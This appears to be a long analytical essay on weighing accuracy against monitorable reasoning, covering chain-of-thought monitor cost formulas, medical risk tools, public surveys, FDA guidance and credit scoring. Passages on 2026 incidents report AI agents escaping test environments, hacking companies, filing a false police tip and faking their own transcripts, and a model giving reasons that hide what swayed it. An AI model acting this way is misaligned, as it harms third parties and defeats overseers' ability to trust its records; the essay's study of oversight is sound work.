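Δ_err is the accuracy gained by flagging a faulty derivation, and Δ_clean is the accuracy lost by flagging a sound one. If flagging fixes 30 per cent of faulty derivations and breaks 10 per cent of sound ones, the monitor helps when more than a quarter of its flags are right. In the paper's tests, a monitor could be wrong more than 70 per cent of the time and still help.

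That is harder to achieve than it sounds, because most flags are false alarms when errors are rare. With B's 5 per cent error rate and a catch rate of 0.6, 39 per cent of flags are correct if the false alarm rate is 5 per cent, and only 14 per cent if it is 20 per cent.

A deployer can add this harm to the formula as (1 − e)fsC, where s is the chance that a false alarm turns a correct answer into a wrong one. If s is zero, B beats A even if its monitor flags every case, because reviews are cheap. If s is 10 per cent for both models, A beats B once B's monitor flags more than about 13 per cent of correct answers.

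### Why g-mean² cannot stand in for the catch rate

The monitorability scores that developers publish are poor substitutes for d, because very different monitors can have the same g-mean². Suppose one monitor catches 60 per cent of B's errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of correct answers, while another catches 95 per cent and wrongly flags 40 per cent. Both score 0.57. If reviewers correct every flagged error and introduce no new ones, B costs $204 per case with the first monitor and $46 with the second. If an uncaught error cost only $100, the first monitor would be cheaper, at about $6 per case against $22.

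The score from a hint test measures whether the monitor noticed an influence on the answer, not whether it caught an error. An influenced answer can be right, and a model can make a mistake without any hint. Someone also has to correct the errors the monitor flags. If it flags 80 per cent of errors and reviewers correct three-quarters of those in time, d is 0.6. If reviewers correct only 40 per cent of the flagged errors, d is 0.32, and B is the worse choice.

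False alarm rates can vary widely between monitors. When Yeadon and colleagues had monitors judge physics solutions one step at a time, the monitors missed 42 per cent of faulty solutions on average, but the share of sound solutions they wrongly flagged ranged from 3 per cent for the best monitor to 82 per cent for the worst. A deployer therefore has to measure d and f separately, on its own cases. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* notes that several developers disclose detection rates but that no standard benchmark exists, so their figures are a poor substitute.

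Measuring d takes many cases because only the errors count. In 400 cases, B makes about 20 errors. If oversight catches 12 of them, the 95 per cent interval for d runs from about 0.39 to 0.78. B needs a catch rate of at least 0.44 to beat A, so this test would not show whether it does. With 2,000 cases and 60 of 100 errors caught, the interval is about 0.50 to 0.69, which is entirely above 0.44. Planting known errors is quicker, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

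The test should use the same text the monitor will see in practice. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argues that companies using AI in critical applications should get the full reasoning, since outsiders have few tools for checking how faithful a provider's summary is.

### When the worst errors are the ones that get through

A single value for C is harmless if oversight catches mild and serious errors equally often. Otherwise the deployer should replace the first term with a sum over kinds of error:

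Σ e_k(1 − d_k)C_k

Suppose nine in ten errors cost $1,000 each and the tenth costs $91,000, so the average is still $10,000. If oversight catches 65 per cent of B's mild errors but only 15 per cent of the serious ones, it still catches 60 per cent overall, but B's uncaught errors cost about $403 per case instead of $200. If oversight catches 30 per cent of both kinds of A's errors, A's uncaught errors still cost $280 per case, and A is the better choice. If oversight instead caught 57 per cent of B's mild errors and 90 per cent of the serious ones, B's uncaught errors would cost only about $65 per case.

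Serious errors may be easier or harder to catch than trivial ones. A doctor may notice a dangerous dose and let a trivial mistake pass. But a serious error can also get through because the argument for it is convincing, or because the patient has a rare condition that neither the doctor nor the monitor has seen. The deployer should sort the errors in its test by severity before calculating anything, although there will be few serious ones to count.

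### Changes over time

Both e and d are estimated from past cases, and a change in the data can worsen both at once. If a new disease or a recession produces unfamiliar cases, the model will make more errors and the monitor may catch a smaller share of them. Suppose B's error rate rises from 5 to 7 per cent and its catch rate falls from 0.6 to 0.45. Uncaught errors rise from 2 per cent of cases to 3.85 per cent. Either change alone would have raised them to about 2.8 per cent. The deployer won't see this rise in the number of flags, because nobody reviews the errors the monitor misses. To detect it, the deployer has to have someone regularly and thoroughly check a random sample of unflagged cases.

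The formula also ignores how soon someone discovers a systematic fault. Suppose each model has a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden fault, like the asthma pattern, that causes an extra uncaught error in 1 per cent of cases. If an audit would find B's fault before launch, but A's would take a year to discover, B avoids an expected 0.1 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $10 of harm per case in that year. At the lower catch rate, B trails by $45, so it would still be behind. If the fault affected 5 per cent of cases, B would avoid an expected $50 per case and come out ahead.

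In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the company's current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is hard to test now. The system was not running at the time, which shows why a deployer should count only monitoring that it will pay to run every day. Watts and Sokol argue that labs would be more likely to leave their monitors on if monitoring were cheaper.

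Catching an error after a decision has taken effect helps if the harm can be reversed, as when a bank refunds a wrongly charged fee, but not if a hospital has performed an unnecessary amputation. Watts and Sokol note that labs often monitor chains of thought asynchronously to save money, so the model may act before the monitor has read its reasoning. Suppose oversight detects 60 per cent of B's errors, but half of those only after the decision has taken effect. If the harm is irreversible, d_B is effectively 0.3. B then does more harm than A, which makes fewer errors and whose catch rate is also 0.3. Making the model wait until the monitor has finished would raise d_B back to 0.6, but would cause some delay.

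Uncertainty is another reason for caution. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, argues that governments should keep their later choices open when the risks from AI are uncertain. A hospital could apply the same idea by using B for real decisions while it runs A on the same cases without acting on the results. If A proved safer after a year, the hospital could switch to it, and A's mistakes would not have harmed any patients in the meantime. But if A is better, patients are exposed to B's extra errors during that year.

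### Other ways to catch errors

B has to beat A combined with the better oversight the deployer could buy for the same money. That oversight might not require reading any reasoning.

A program could check A's outputs directly, for example by comparing a recommended dose with the safe range, or a borrower's stated income with a payslip. If such checks raised A's catch rate from 0.3 to 0.5, A would match B. But B could use the same checks, and would stay ahead if they caught an equal share of its remaining errors. A fair comparison therefore gives each model the best affordable checks. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* similarly calls for developers to measure how much access to the chain of thought improves a monitor's performance over access to the model's actions alone.

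Checks on outputs work best when wrong answers are easy to recognize. According to Watts and Sokol, these checks catch harmful actions directly but miss bad intentions until the model acts on them. Another option is an activation probe, which checks the model's internal signals for signs of a problem. It works without a chain of thought, but its developers need labelled examples of the problem, and it may miss kinds they did not anticipate. Watts and Sokol propose building language models with separate modules for dangerous skills, so that a monitor can see which ones a model is using. This might reveal an agent planning a cyberattack, but a hospital is usually more worried about an ordinary wrong diagnosis.

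The deployer could also run a second model and have a person review every case where the two disagree. If A is wrong on 4 per cent of yes-or-no decisions, the second model is wrong on 6 per cent, and their errors are independent, the second model will disagree with 94 per cent of A's errors. But real models tend to make the same mistakes because they learn from similar data. If the second model repeats half of A's errors, the catch rate is 0.5, assuming the reviewer always settles the disagreement correctly. The second model could be B, which would let the deployer keep A's accuracy and still read B's reasoning.

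Alternatively, A could refer its least certain cases to a person. Suppose the least certain 10 per cent of cases contain half of A's errors, so A is wrong about a fifth of them. If a person decides those cases instead, at $50 each, and gets a tenth of them wrong, the overall error rate falls from 4 to 3 per cent. Referral doesn't help if the person does no better than A on those cases, or if A is confidently wrong, as a model that had learned the asthma pattern would be.

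| Option | Uncaught errors per 10,000 cases | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| A with its original oversight | 280 | $283 |
| A with referral of uncertain cases | 240 | $248 |
| A with output checks (d = 0.5) | 200 | $203 |
| A with a second model (d = 0.5) | 200 | $203 |
| B (d = 0.6) | 200 | $204 |
| B (d = 0.35) | 325 | $328 |

These costs leave out the checks and the second model, which are usually cheap compared with $200. The three options at about $203 are too close for the formula to separate, so the choice would depend on which catch rates the deployer had measured and which it had only hoped for. The deployer should also consider reviewing every case, because a review that corrects any error it finds is worth its $50 cost whenever the chance of an error is above 0.5 per cent, and even A is wrong 4 per cent of the time. Real reviewers miss errors, and a hospital may not have enough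 reviewers, but at these prices it should at least try to review many more cases.

### When other people bear the cost

So far, C has included all the harm, whoever suffers it. A deployer that pays for only part of the harm may choose differently. Suppose an uncaught error does $10,000 of harm, of which the deployer pays $100 and the patient or borrower bears the rest. For the deployer, A costs $5.80 per case and B, with a catch rate of 0.6, costs $5.88. Choosing A over B therefore saves the deployer 8 cents per case but costs everyone else $79. The deployer would choose B only if each uncaught error cost it more than about $109.

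Developers face a similar temptation, because much of the benefit of a monitorable model goes to other people. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) suggests that developers might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less readable, though other considerations may override this. A company that turns down such a change may lose customers to one that doesn't. *astra is hard to monitor* warns of a race to the bottom and calls for rules if they prove necessary. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) observed that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time, and that nobody knows who is responsible for making sure the right trend prevails.

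O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, object to this because they hold that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. They argue that advances in capability must not reduce our ability to scrutinise AI. They begin with the incidents of 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

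Such cases are hard to deal with partly because of existing law. Most ordinary criminal statutes require proof that the defendant acted knowingly, according to the legal site Just Security, and hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in, according to Sokhansanj's *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026). If an agent breaks in without instructions, its written reasoning may be the best evidence of what it was trying to do and whether its operator ignored a warning.

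*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI agents that break the law could threaten life, liberty and the rule of law. It proposes giving agents legal duties about as broad as those of humans, and requiring that agents be designed to meet those duties. Enforcing them would presumably also require evidence of why an agent acted.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much can depend on this evidence. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not question the main model involved, and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and the agents' message board. But the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts, and METR found small successful fakes in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. As Henry points out, the investigators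 mostly had the system's account of itself. Readable reasoning can therefore help establish responsibility, but a court would want separate records of what the agent did.

Accountability also affects the deployer's own calculation. If injured people can prove what went wrong, the deployer can expect to pay for more of the harm, perhaps more than the $109 per error at which B becomes the cheaper choice for it. If a model's opacity makes their claims hard to prove, the deployer has another reason to prefer the opaque model. A hospital's risk score has no intentions for a court to examine, so a patient harmed by one needs a true account of how it was produced. A transparent model provides that account, but a chain of thought may be inaccurate.

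The reply is that delay and lower accuracy harm people too. If oversight catches only 35 per cent of B's errors, choosing B over A for the sake of accountability means 45 more uncaught errors per 10,000 cases. Waiting for a better monitorable model can do even more harm. Suppose a hospital's doctors make 500 uncaught errors a year in 10,000 cases, and A would reduce that to 280. Each year of waiting harms 220 people. Few of them will know that A would have spared them, so most cannot hold anyone accountable.

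Some critics also doubt that transparency reveals much. R Street's *How (and how not) to fix AI* supports transparency rules for risk scores in criminal justice, because the public has a long-standing interest in scrutinising the courts, but says the rules may reveal little about how advanced models work. LawAI, which Winter directs, accepts that premature or overly burdensome rules could stifle useful innovation, and suggests that some rules take effect only once AI has made compliance cheap. In its example, a rule on exporting risky models would begin once an automated checker had false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 per cent and cost at most $10,000 per model.

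A rule requiring monitorable reasoning could similarly take effect only once monitors reach a certain catch rate. But models may become harder to monitor in the meantime, in which case the rule would never take effect. Other rules could provide some accountability without requiring a less accurate model. After the summer's incidents, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting and the ability to investigate serious cases.

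With B's catch rate at 0.6, both sides would choose B, because it is easier to hold to account and does less harm. At 0.35, B costs $45 more per case than A, and someone has to decide whether accountability is worth that much. O'Keefe and Winter's principle, taken literally, would require accepting any extra cost. That goes too far for a pneumonia model whose results a hospital can compare with its patients' outcomes. The principle is more reasonable for agents that can do serious damage and hide the evidence, because nobody could measure A's error rate or catch rate well enough to trust the $45 estimate.

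## Diagnosis, risk scores and screening in medicine

Three tools already used in hospitals show how much the value of readable reasoning can vary: a seizure score that a doctor can add up by hand, a sepsis model whose formula the vendor kept secret, and a neural network that helps radiologists read mammograms. The neural network has the strongest evidence behind it, although nobody can read its reasoning.

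### A seizure score with six items

Some hospital patients have seizures with no visible signs. Only an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, can detect them. Long recordings are costly and uncomfortable, and *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* notes that monitoring some patients for longer may restrict access for others where equipment is scarce.

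The 2HELPS2B score estimates who needs a long recording. Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, set out the whole rule:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| Repeating discharges or slow waves on one side of the brain, or independent discharges on both | 1 |
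| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of those patterns | 1 |
| An earlier seizure, or a suspected recent one | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

A score of 0 means a seizure risk below 5 per cent. The predicted risk is 12 per cent for one point, 27 per cent for two and 50 per cent for three, and it reaches 88 per cent for five or more.

An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the items and their points. In *Comparison of machine learning models for seizure prediction in hospitalized patients*, Struck, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) compared the score with a neural network and with elastic net, a form of logistic regression that shrinks its weights to avoid overfitting. They trained all three on 60 per cent of 7,716 recordings and tested them on the other 3,087. Using only the training data, RiskSLIM produced the same six items and points as in the original study.

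| | Neural network | Elastic net | 2HELPS2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Patients classed as low risk | 38% | 31% | 43% |
| Low-risk patients who had no seizure | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The network's lead of 0.02 in AUC was statistically significant, but it didn't help at the cut-off that doctors use. The score cleared about 154 more patients than the network did. If 97 per cent of them were cleared correctly, about 5 would have had a seizure and 149 would have avoided unnecessary monitoring. Using a cut-off of 5 per cent means treating a missed seizure as 19 times as bad as unnecessary monitoring, so the 5 extra misses are as bad as 95 unnecessary recordings, which is fewer than the 149 avoided. The result is close to a tie, though, because rounding in the 97 per cent figures could account for another dozen missed seizures. Still, a hospital that chose the network for its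 higher AUC would have gained little or nothing.

All three models used findings that a specialist had already identified in the EEG. A network given the raw recording might have had a larger advantage, as networks do with other images and signals.

The 2020 study tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres. The score's AUC was 0.804, and seizures were somewhat more common than predicted at most scores. For example, 34 per cent of patients who scored 2 had a seizure, compared with a predicted 27 per cent. When the researchers calculated the score from only the first hour of recording, 3.1 per cent of patients who scored 0 went on to have a seizure. The researchers recommend stopping after that hour for a score of 0, recording for 12 hours for a score of 1, and recording for at least 24 hours for anything higher.

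According to Duke University's *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*, two hospitals that used the score for a year cut monitoring time per patient by 63.6 per cent. This allowed them to monitor nearly three times as many patients and saved $6.1 million. The increase in patients follows from the cut in time, since equipment that spends 36.4 per cent as long on each patient can serve 2.7 times as many. Duke researchers helped develop the score, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from other changes at the hospitals. The figures also don't show how many seizures the shorter recordings missed.

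Because doctors can read the score, they can correct it at the bedside. Suppose a patient's only point is for an earlier seizure, and the doctor learns from the family that the episode was a faint. The doctor can remove the point, which lowers the recommended recording from 12 hours to one. With the neural network, the doctor would have to change the input and run the model again, and would not know beforehand whether that entry mattered.

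### A sepsis model with a secret formula

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which supplies electronic health records, built a model that alerts staff to patients who may be developing sepsis. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, the first version was a penalised logistic regression, which added up weights for facts such as laboratory results and medication. Like the COMPAS score used in US courts, it was opaque mainly because its owner did not publish it.

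Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range across hospitals from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

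The best-known outside test, by Wong and colleagues in 2021, found that the model caught 33 per cent of admitted patients with sepsis, and that 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. For every 100 patients it flagged, it therefore raised 88 false alarms and missed about 24 others with sepsis. The alerts can still do more good than harm if the benefit of one early warning outweighs the harm of about seven false alarms, provided that staff keep responding to alerts and had not already noticed sepsis in the 12 patients who had it. The 24 missed patients are more worrying, especially if staff took the lack of an alert as reassurance.

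The main failure was a lack of testing, though publishing the formula would have helped hospitals in one way. The model used medication data, and doctors order certain drugs when they already suspect sepsis. The weights would have shown whether those orders raised the score. If they did, part of the model's apparent skill came from doctors' own suspicions. But the weights would not have revealed an AUC of 0.65, which depends on the hospital's patients and on when its staff record data. To measure that, a hospital has to test the model on its own records, which it could have done without seeing the formula. Many didn't. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them first.

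That study evaluated Epic's second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The second version's worst result was about as good as the first version's best. Its performance still varied widely between sites, and it produced a great many alerts, most of which were still false alarms. The researchers recommend that each hospital test the model locally and find ways to silence repeated alerts.

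A hospital that tests a model on its own patients should count only the alerts that came early enough to change their care. The model scores each patient repeatedly, and many studies judge it by the patient's highest score. That score may come only after doctors have started treatment, when an alert is useless.

### Breast screening and the Swedish trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to that standard or to reading supported by Transpara, a neural network that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist read the lower-scoring mammograms, two read the highest-scoring ones, and the radiologists could use the software's findings.

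*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early analysis of 80,033 women that left open whether the software increased detection. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The false positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a later analysis in which the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29 per cent, and radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do.

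Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, are a better guide. If AI software helps radiologists find dangerous tumours earlier, fewer should appear between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a trial of about 106,000 women in which interval cancers were 12 per cent less common in the software group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial achieved its aim, which was to show that the software was not appreciably worse. Screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers with the software and 73.8 per cent without it, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

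In the trial, software-supported reading missed fewer cancers, caused no more false alarms and took less work. With results like these, a screening programme doesn't need to decide how to weigh missed cancers against false alarms. It also doesn't need to know how often radiologists catch the software's errors, because the trial counted the errors that remained after they had done any checking.

An explanation of each score would have added little to the decision to adopt the software. Explanations might have helped radiologists with individual scans, although heat maps made little difference in the experiments with clinicians. Explanations would be more useful when the software changes. The trial tested version 1.7, which *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top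 score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for version 1.7. Both versions gave the top score to about 45 per cent of interval cancers.

In a programme run like the trial, the score also decides which women's scans a second radiologist reads, so a new version that looks like an improvement also changes who gets a second reading. The trial did not measure the effect of that change, and repeating it for every update would take years. A programme can instead run each new version on stored scans with known outcomes and keep counting interval cancers after the switch. If staff could read the network's rule, they could also see what had changed and concentrate their tests there.

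### Whether a trial can replace an explanation

The screening trial fits the ethicist Alex John London's argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors already accept treatments they cannot explain if trials show that they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood.

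Following earlier work on expert systems, London also says that a real justification of a medical recommendation would require a model of the causes at work and a set of principles for acting on it. For much of medicine, nobody has a reliable model of the causes. Requiring one from software would hold it to a standard that doctors often fail to meet, and could deny patients a more accurate tool.

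One reply to the comparison with drugs is that a lithium tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital, while the first Epic sepsis model ranged from useless to fairly good depending on where it ran. Hospitals can deal with this by testing a model locally and continuing to test it. This works well when outcomes are known quickly, as with sepsis, but interval cancers can take years to appear. In the meantime, a readable rule lets staff see which changes could affect it. A hospital that changes how it reports EEG findings will know to recheck 2HELPS2B, because the affected items are listed on the scorecard.

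Another reply is that a trial shows that a tool helps on average, but a doctor has to decide about one patient, who may differ from everyone in the trial. Drugs have the same problem, but a doctor can often see whether lithium is helping and stop it if it isn't. A doctor gets no such warning when a tool wrongly clears a mammogram. A trial of the pneumonia network could also have missed the harm to asthmatic patients.

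This reply is strongest for tools like the seizure score, where a doctor can see that a point doesn't apply and remove it, and weaker for explanations added to an opaque model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians working with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. That is possible, but experiments so far have mostly found small gains or none.

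Some philosophers also argue that a less accurate model could produce better results if doctors understood it well enough to use it properly. This is a good objection to choosing a model by its test score. It is a weaker objection to choosing one by trial results, because a trial measures what happens when doctors use the model, including when they misunderstand or ignore it.

London's argument gives good support for using the mammography software in the version and setting that the trial tested, but none for using the first Epic model, which hospitals could not read or rely on. Most of the disagreement is about tools that have good test scores but no trial. For those, I expect a readable rule to be worth some loss of accuracy, because it gives the hospital a second way to find faults.

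### What the public would trade

Patients may not want what philosophers want for them. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, ran two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members of the public who heard from experts and deliberated for five days. The jurors chose between three imaginary systems in four settings. These are their votes:

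| Setting | Full explanation, less accurate than experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two medical settings, 86 and 92 per cent of jurors chose the most accurate system. Jurors pointed out that stroke patients rarely get an explanation of how doctors reached the diagnosis. One compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". In recruitment and criminal justice, jurors wanted people to be able to learn from a decision and improve their prospects. They also thought the data in those settings were more subjective and more likely to be biased.

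The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses in the other settings were people who would use the systems. This may have widened the difference in the votes. The jurors also had to take the accuracy figures as given. A hospital choosing a sepsis model when Epic's first version was in use would have had a vendor accuracy figure that was too high. The votes show that people will give up an explanation for accuracy they believe in. Jurors may have voted differently on criminal justice partly because they doubted that anyone could measure accuracy there.

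*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. When asked only how important it was that an AI's decisions could be explained, people gave an average rating of about 3.7 out of 5, and higher ratings when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. The ratings hardly changed across imagined systems with accuracies from 60 to 90 per cent.

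Two of the studies then had participants move a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions that had made them value explanations most. The lean was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The result is also hard to apply to real choices, because no hospital would consider a model that was not at all accurate. Hospitals usually have to decide whether to give up one or two points of accuracy, which neither study tested.

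Doctors may value explanations more than patients do, because doctors can be held accountable for a decision, while patients already rely on someone else's judgement. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88 per cent preferred explainable AI, though it did not ask how much accuracy they would give up for it.

### How US rules treat software that a clinician can check

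In the United States, whether a clinician can check a program's reasoning also affects whether it needs regulatory oversight. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include a good deal of software. A 2016 law excludes some programs that support clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The guidance is not binding. A program has to meet all four of these conditions:

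1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an EEG.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

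Software can meet the fourth condition without using a transparent model. FDA recommends a plain-language description of the inputs, the general method, which may be machine learning, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing data. Accuracy figures alone are not enough. In one of FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It does not meet the condition because clinicians cannot see which inputs it used, how representative the data were or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

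A program also fails the fourth condition if the decision is urgent, because a clinician would not have time to review anything. FDA adds that people are more likely to defer to a machine when they are in a hurry. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) explains that the 2022 version treated urgency under the third condition. The law firm thinks the overall approach is unchanged, and notes that FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical.

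Under these rules, the mammography software is a device because it analyses images. A program that raises an alarm for sepsis is also a device, even if its formula is published. The seizure score is less clear. A program that read the EEG itself would be a device, but one that added up points from a neurologist's report might be exempt. However, the FDA treats programs that predict heart attacks and similar events over the next 24 hours as devices, and it may also consider a seizure risk over two or three days urgent.

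The exemption gives developers a reason to make their software easier to check. It also depends on clinicians catching mistakes in the recommendations they can review, and the experiments give little reason to expect they will. An exempt program may reach a hospital without any FDA review of its accuracy, so the hospital needs to test it at least as carefully as a regulated one.

### Language models used for diagnosis

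A language model that suggests diagnoses from a patient's symptoms and test results could fall within these rules. FDA says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against a program that gives a clinician a list of possible diagnoses, as long as the clinician reviews the output and the program meets the other conditions. The same policy covers a program that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. Software that advises patients directly remains a device. Covington notes that the guidance contains little about consumer tools or AI.

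Accuracy depends heavily on the model and the cases. GPT-4 was right in at least three-quarters of the cases in the radiology trial, and current models are several generations newer, so they would probably do better. But tests on written cases overstate any model's accuracy, because someone has already taken the history and chosen the facts to include. A hospital should test a model on its own staff's notes, including incomplete ones.

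A language model's written reasons may omit something that influenced its diagnosis, even when they appear to meet the fourth condition by naming the relevant findings and connecting them to the diagnosis. In the thyroid tests by Bürger and colleagues, the patient's sex changed some diagnoses without appearing as a reason, and when the patient's opinion shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers, the model gave reasons that sounded independent of that opinion. A clinician who reviewed those reasons would be checking the wrong basis, and FDA's guidance includes no test for such omissions.

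A hospital can avoid the problem by judging the model as the Swedish trial judged Transpara, comparing what happens to patients when clinicians use it with what happens when they don't. But developers replace language models within months, and a trial of a rare or slow outcome takes years. One option is to keep using the tested version for as long as the developer supports it. Before switching, the hospital can repeat its accuracy and hint tests on the new version, using the same past cases.

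## Credit decisions and supervision in finance

A lender can estimate the cost of its mistakes more easily than a hospital can, because bad loans and refusals of good borrowers both cost it money, and most bad loans show up within a year or two. But it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a model can reject good borrowers for years before anyone notices.

### What 50 fewer defaults are worth

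Suppose a bank earns $800 on a good loan and loses $6,000 on a default. One default then cancels the profit on 7.5 good loans, and the bank should expect to lose money on any loan with a probability of default above 800/6,800, or about 11.8 per cent, so it refuses loans above that threshold.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 applicants would default. A lender using either a points table or an opaque model would refuse 1,800 good borrowers, but with the opaque model it would refuse 50 more defaulters than with the table.

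| | Lend to everyone | Points table | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good loans made | 9,000 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Defaulters accepted | 1,000 | 400 | 350 |
| Profit | $1.20 million | $3.36 million | $3.66 million |

The opaque model earns $300,000 more, or $30 per applicant. It would lose that advantage if it also refused 375 more good borrowers.

The bank could also lose it through a single hidden fault. Imagine that in an earlier downturn the bank let struggling customers skip payments, helped them recover, and recorded only that they had repaid. The model might then learn that a payment holiday is a good sign, much as the pneumonia models learned that asthma was. Next year's applicants include 400 who had a payment holiday but will get no such help this time. The model accepts them all, and a quarter default. The average loss per loan is 0.25 × $6,000 − 0.75 × $800 = $900, so the fault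 costs $360,000.

The bank doesn't know whether its model has such a fault. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected loss is $36,000 a year, and the opaque model is still clearly better. Even if reading the points table were certain to reveal the same fault, the table would be the better choice only if the chance exceeded 83 per cent. A fault that affected 4,000 borrowers would cost $3.6 million, and a 10 per cent chance would then be enough to favour the table. Faults that large are most likely in a recession, though a recession could also cause the points table to misjudge borrowers.

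A fault that makes the model refuse good borrowers costs the bank less but may last longer, because the people refused leave no repayment record that the bank could use to correct the model. If the model wrongly refuses 400 people of whom only 5 per cent would default, the bank forgoes $184,000. Its accounts don't include what those people lost by being refused.

### Measuring profit

If refusing a defaulter counts as a true positive and refusing a good borrower as a false positive, the profit a model adds over lending to everyone is

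$6,000 × TP − $800 × FP

This equals net benefit at the 11.8 per cent threshold, multiplied by $6,000 and the number of applicants. Ranking credit models by net benefit at that threshold therefore gives the same order as ranking them by profit, as long as every loan has the same costs.

Loans differ in size and in how much the lender recovers after a default. *Forecasting Probability of Default for Consumer Loan Management with Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) therefore calculates profit from the amount lent and a recovery rate for each customer, and relates the cut-off to the lender's total expected loss. If the lender recovers 40 per cent, a default on a $10,000 loan loses $6,000 and a default on a $50,000 loan loses $30,000. A model that misses fewer defaulters can therefore still lose more money if the ones it misses have the largest loans.

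Small gains in how well a model ranks borrowers can be worth a lot to a big lender. *Credit acceptance process strategy case studies* (2014) estimated that improving the Gini statistic (twice the AUC, minus one) by 5 per cent could add about $500,000 a month to profit in the process it studied. The gain depends on how much a bank lends, so another bank would have to repeat the calculation with its own loans.

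A developer can also build a transparent model around these costs from the start. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, search for the points table that maximises

Σ wᵢ × NB(pᵢ) − c × (number of items in the table)

where NB(pᵢ) is the net benefit at threshold pᵢ, wᵢ is the weight on that threshold, and c is a penalty for each item. The bank in the example would put most of the weight near 11.8 per cent. Chi and Birbil report that their tables do as well as or better than other scoring tables, logistic regression and decision trees. Those are all fairly simple models, so the comparison doesn't show how much profit a bank would give up by not using boosted trees.

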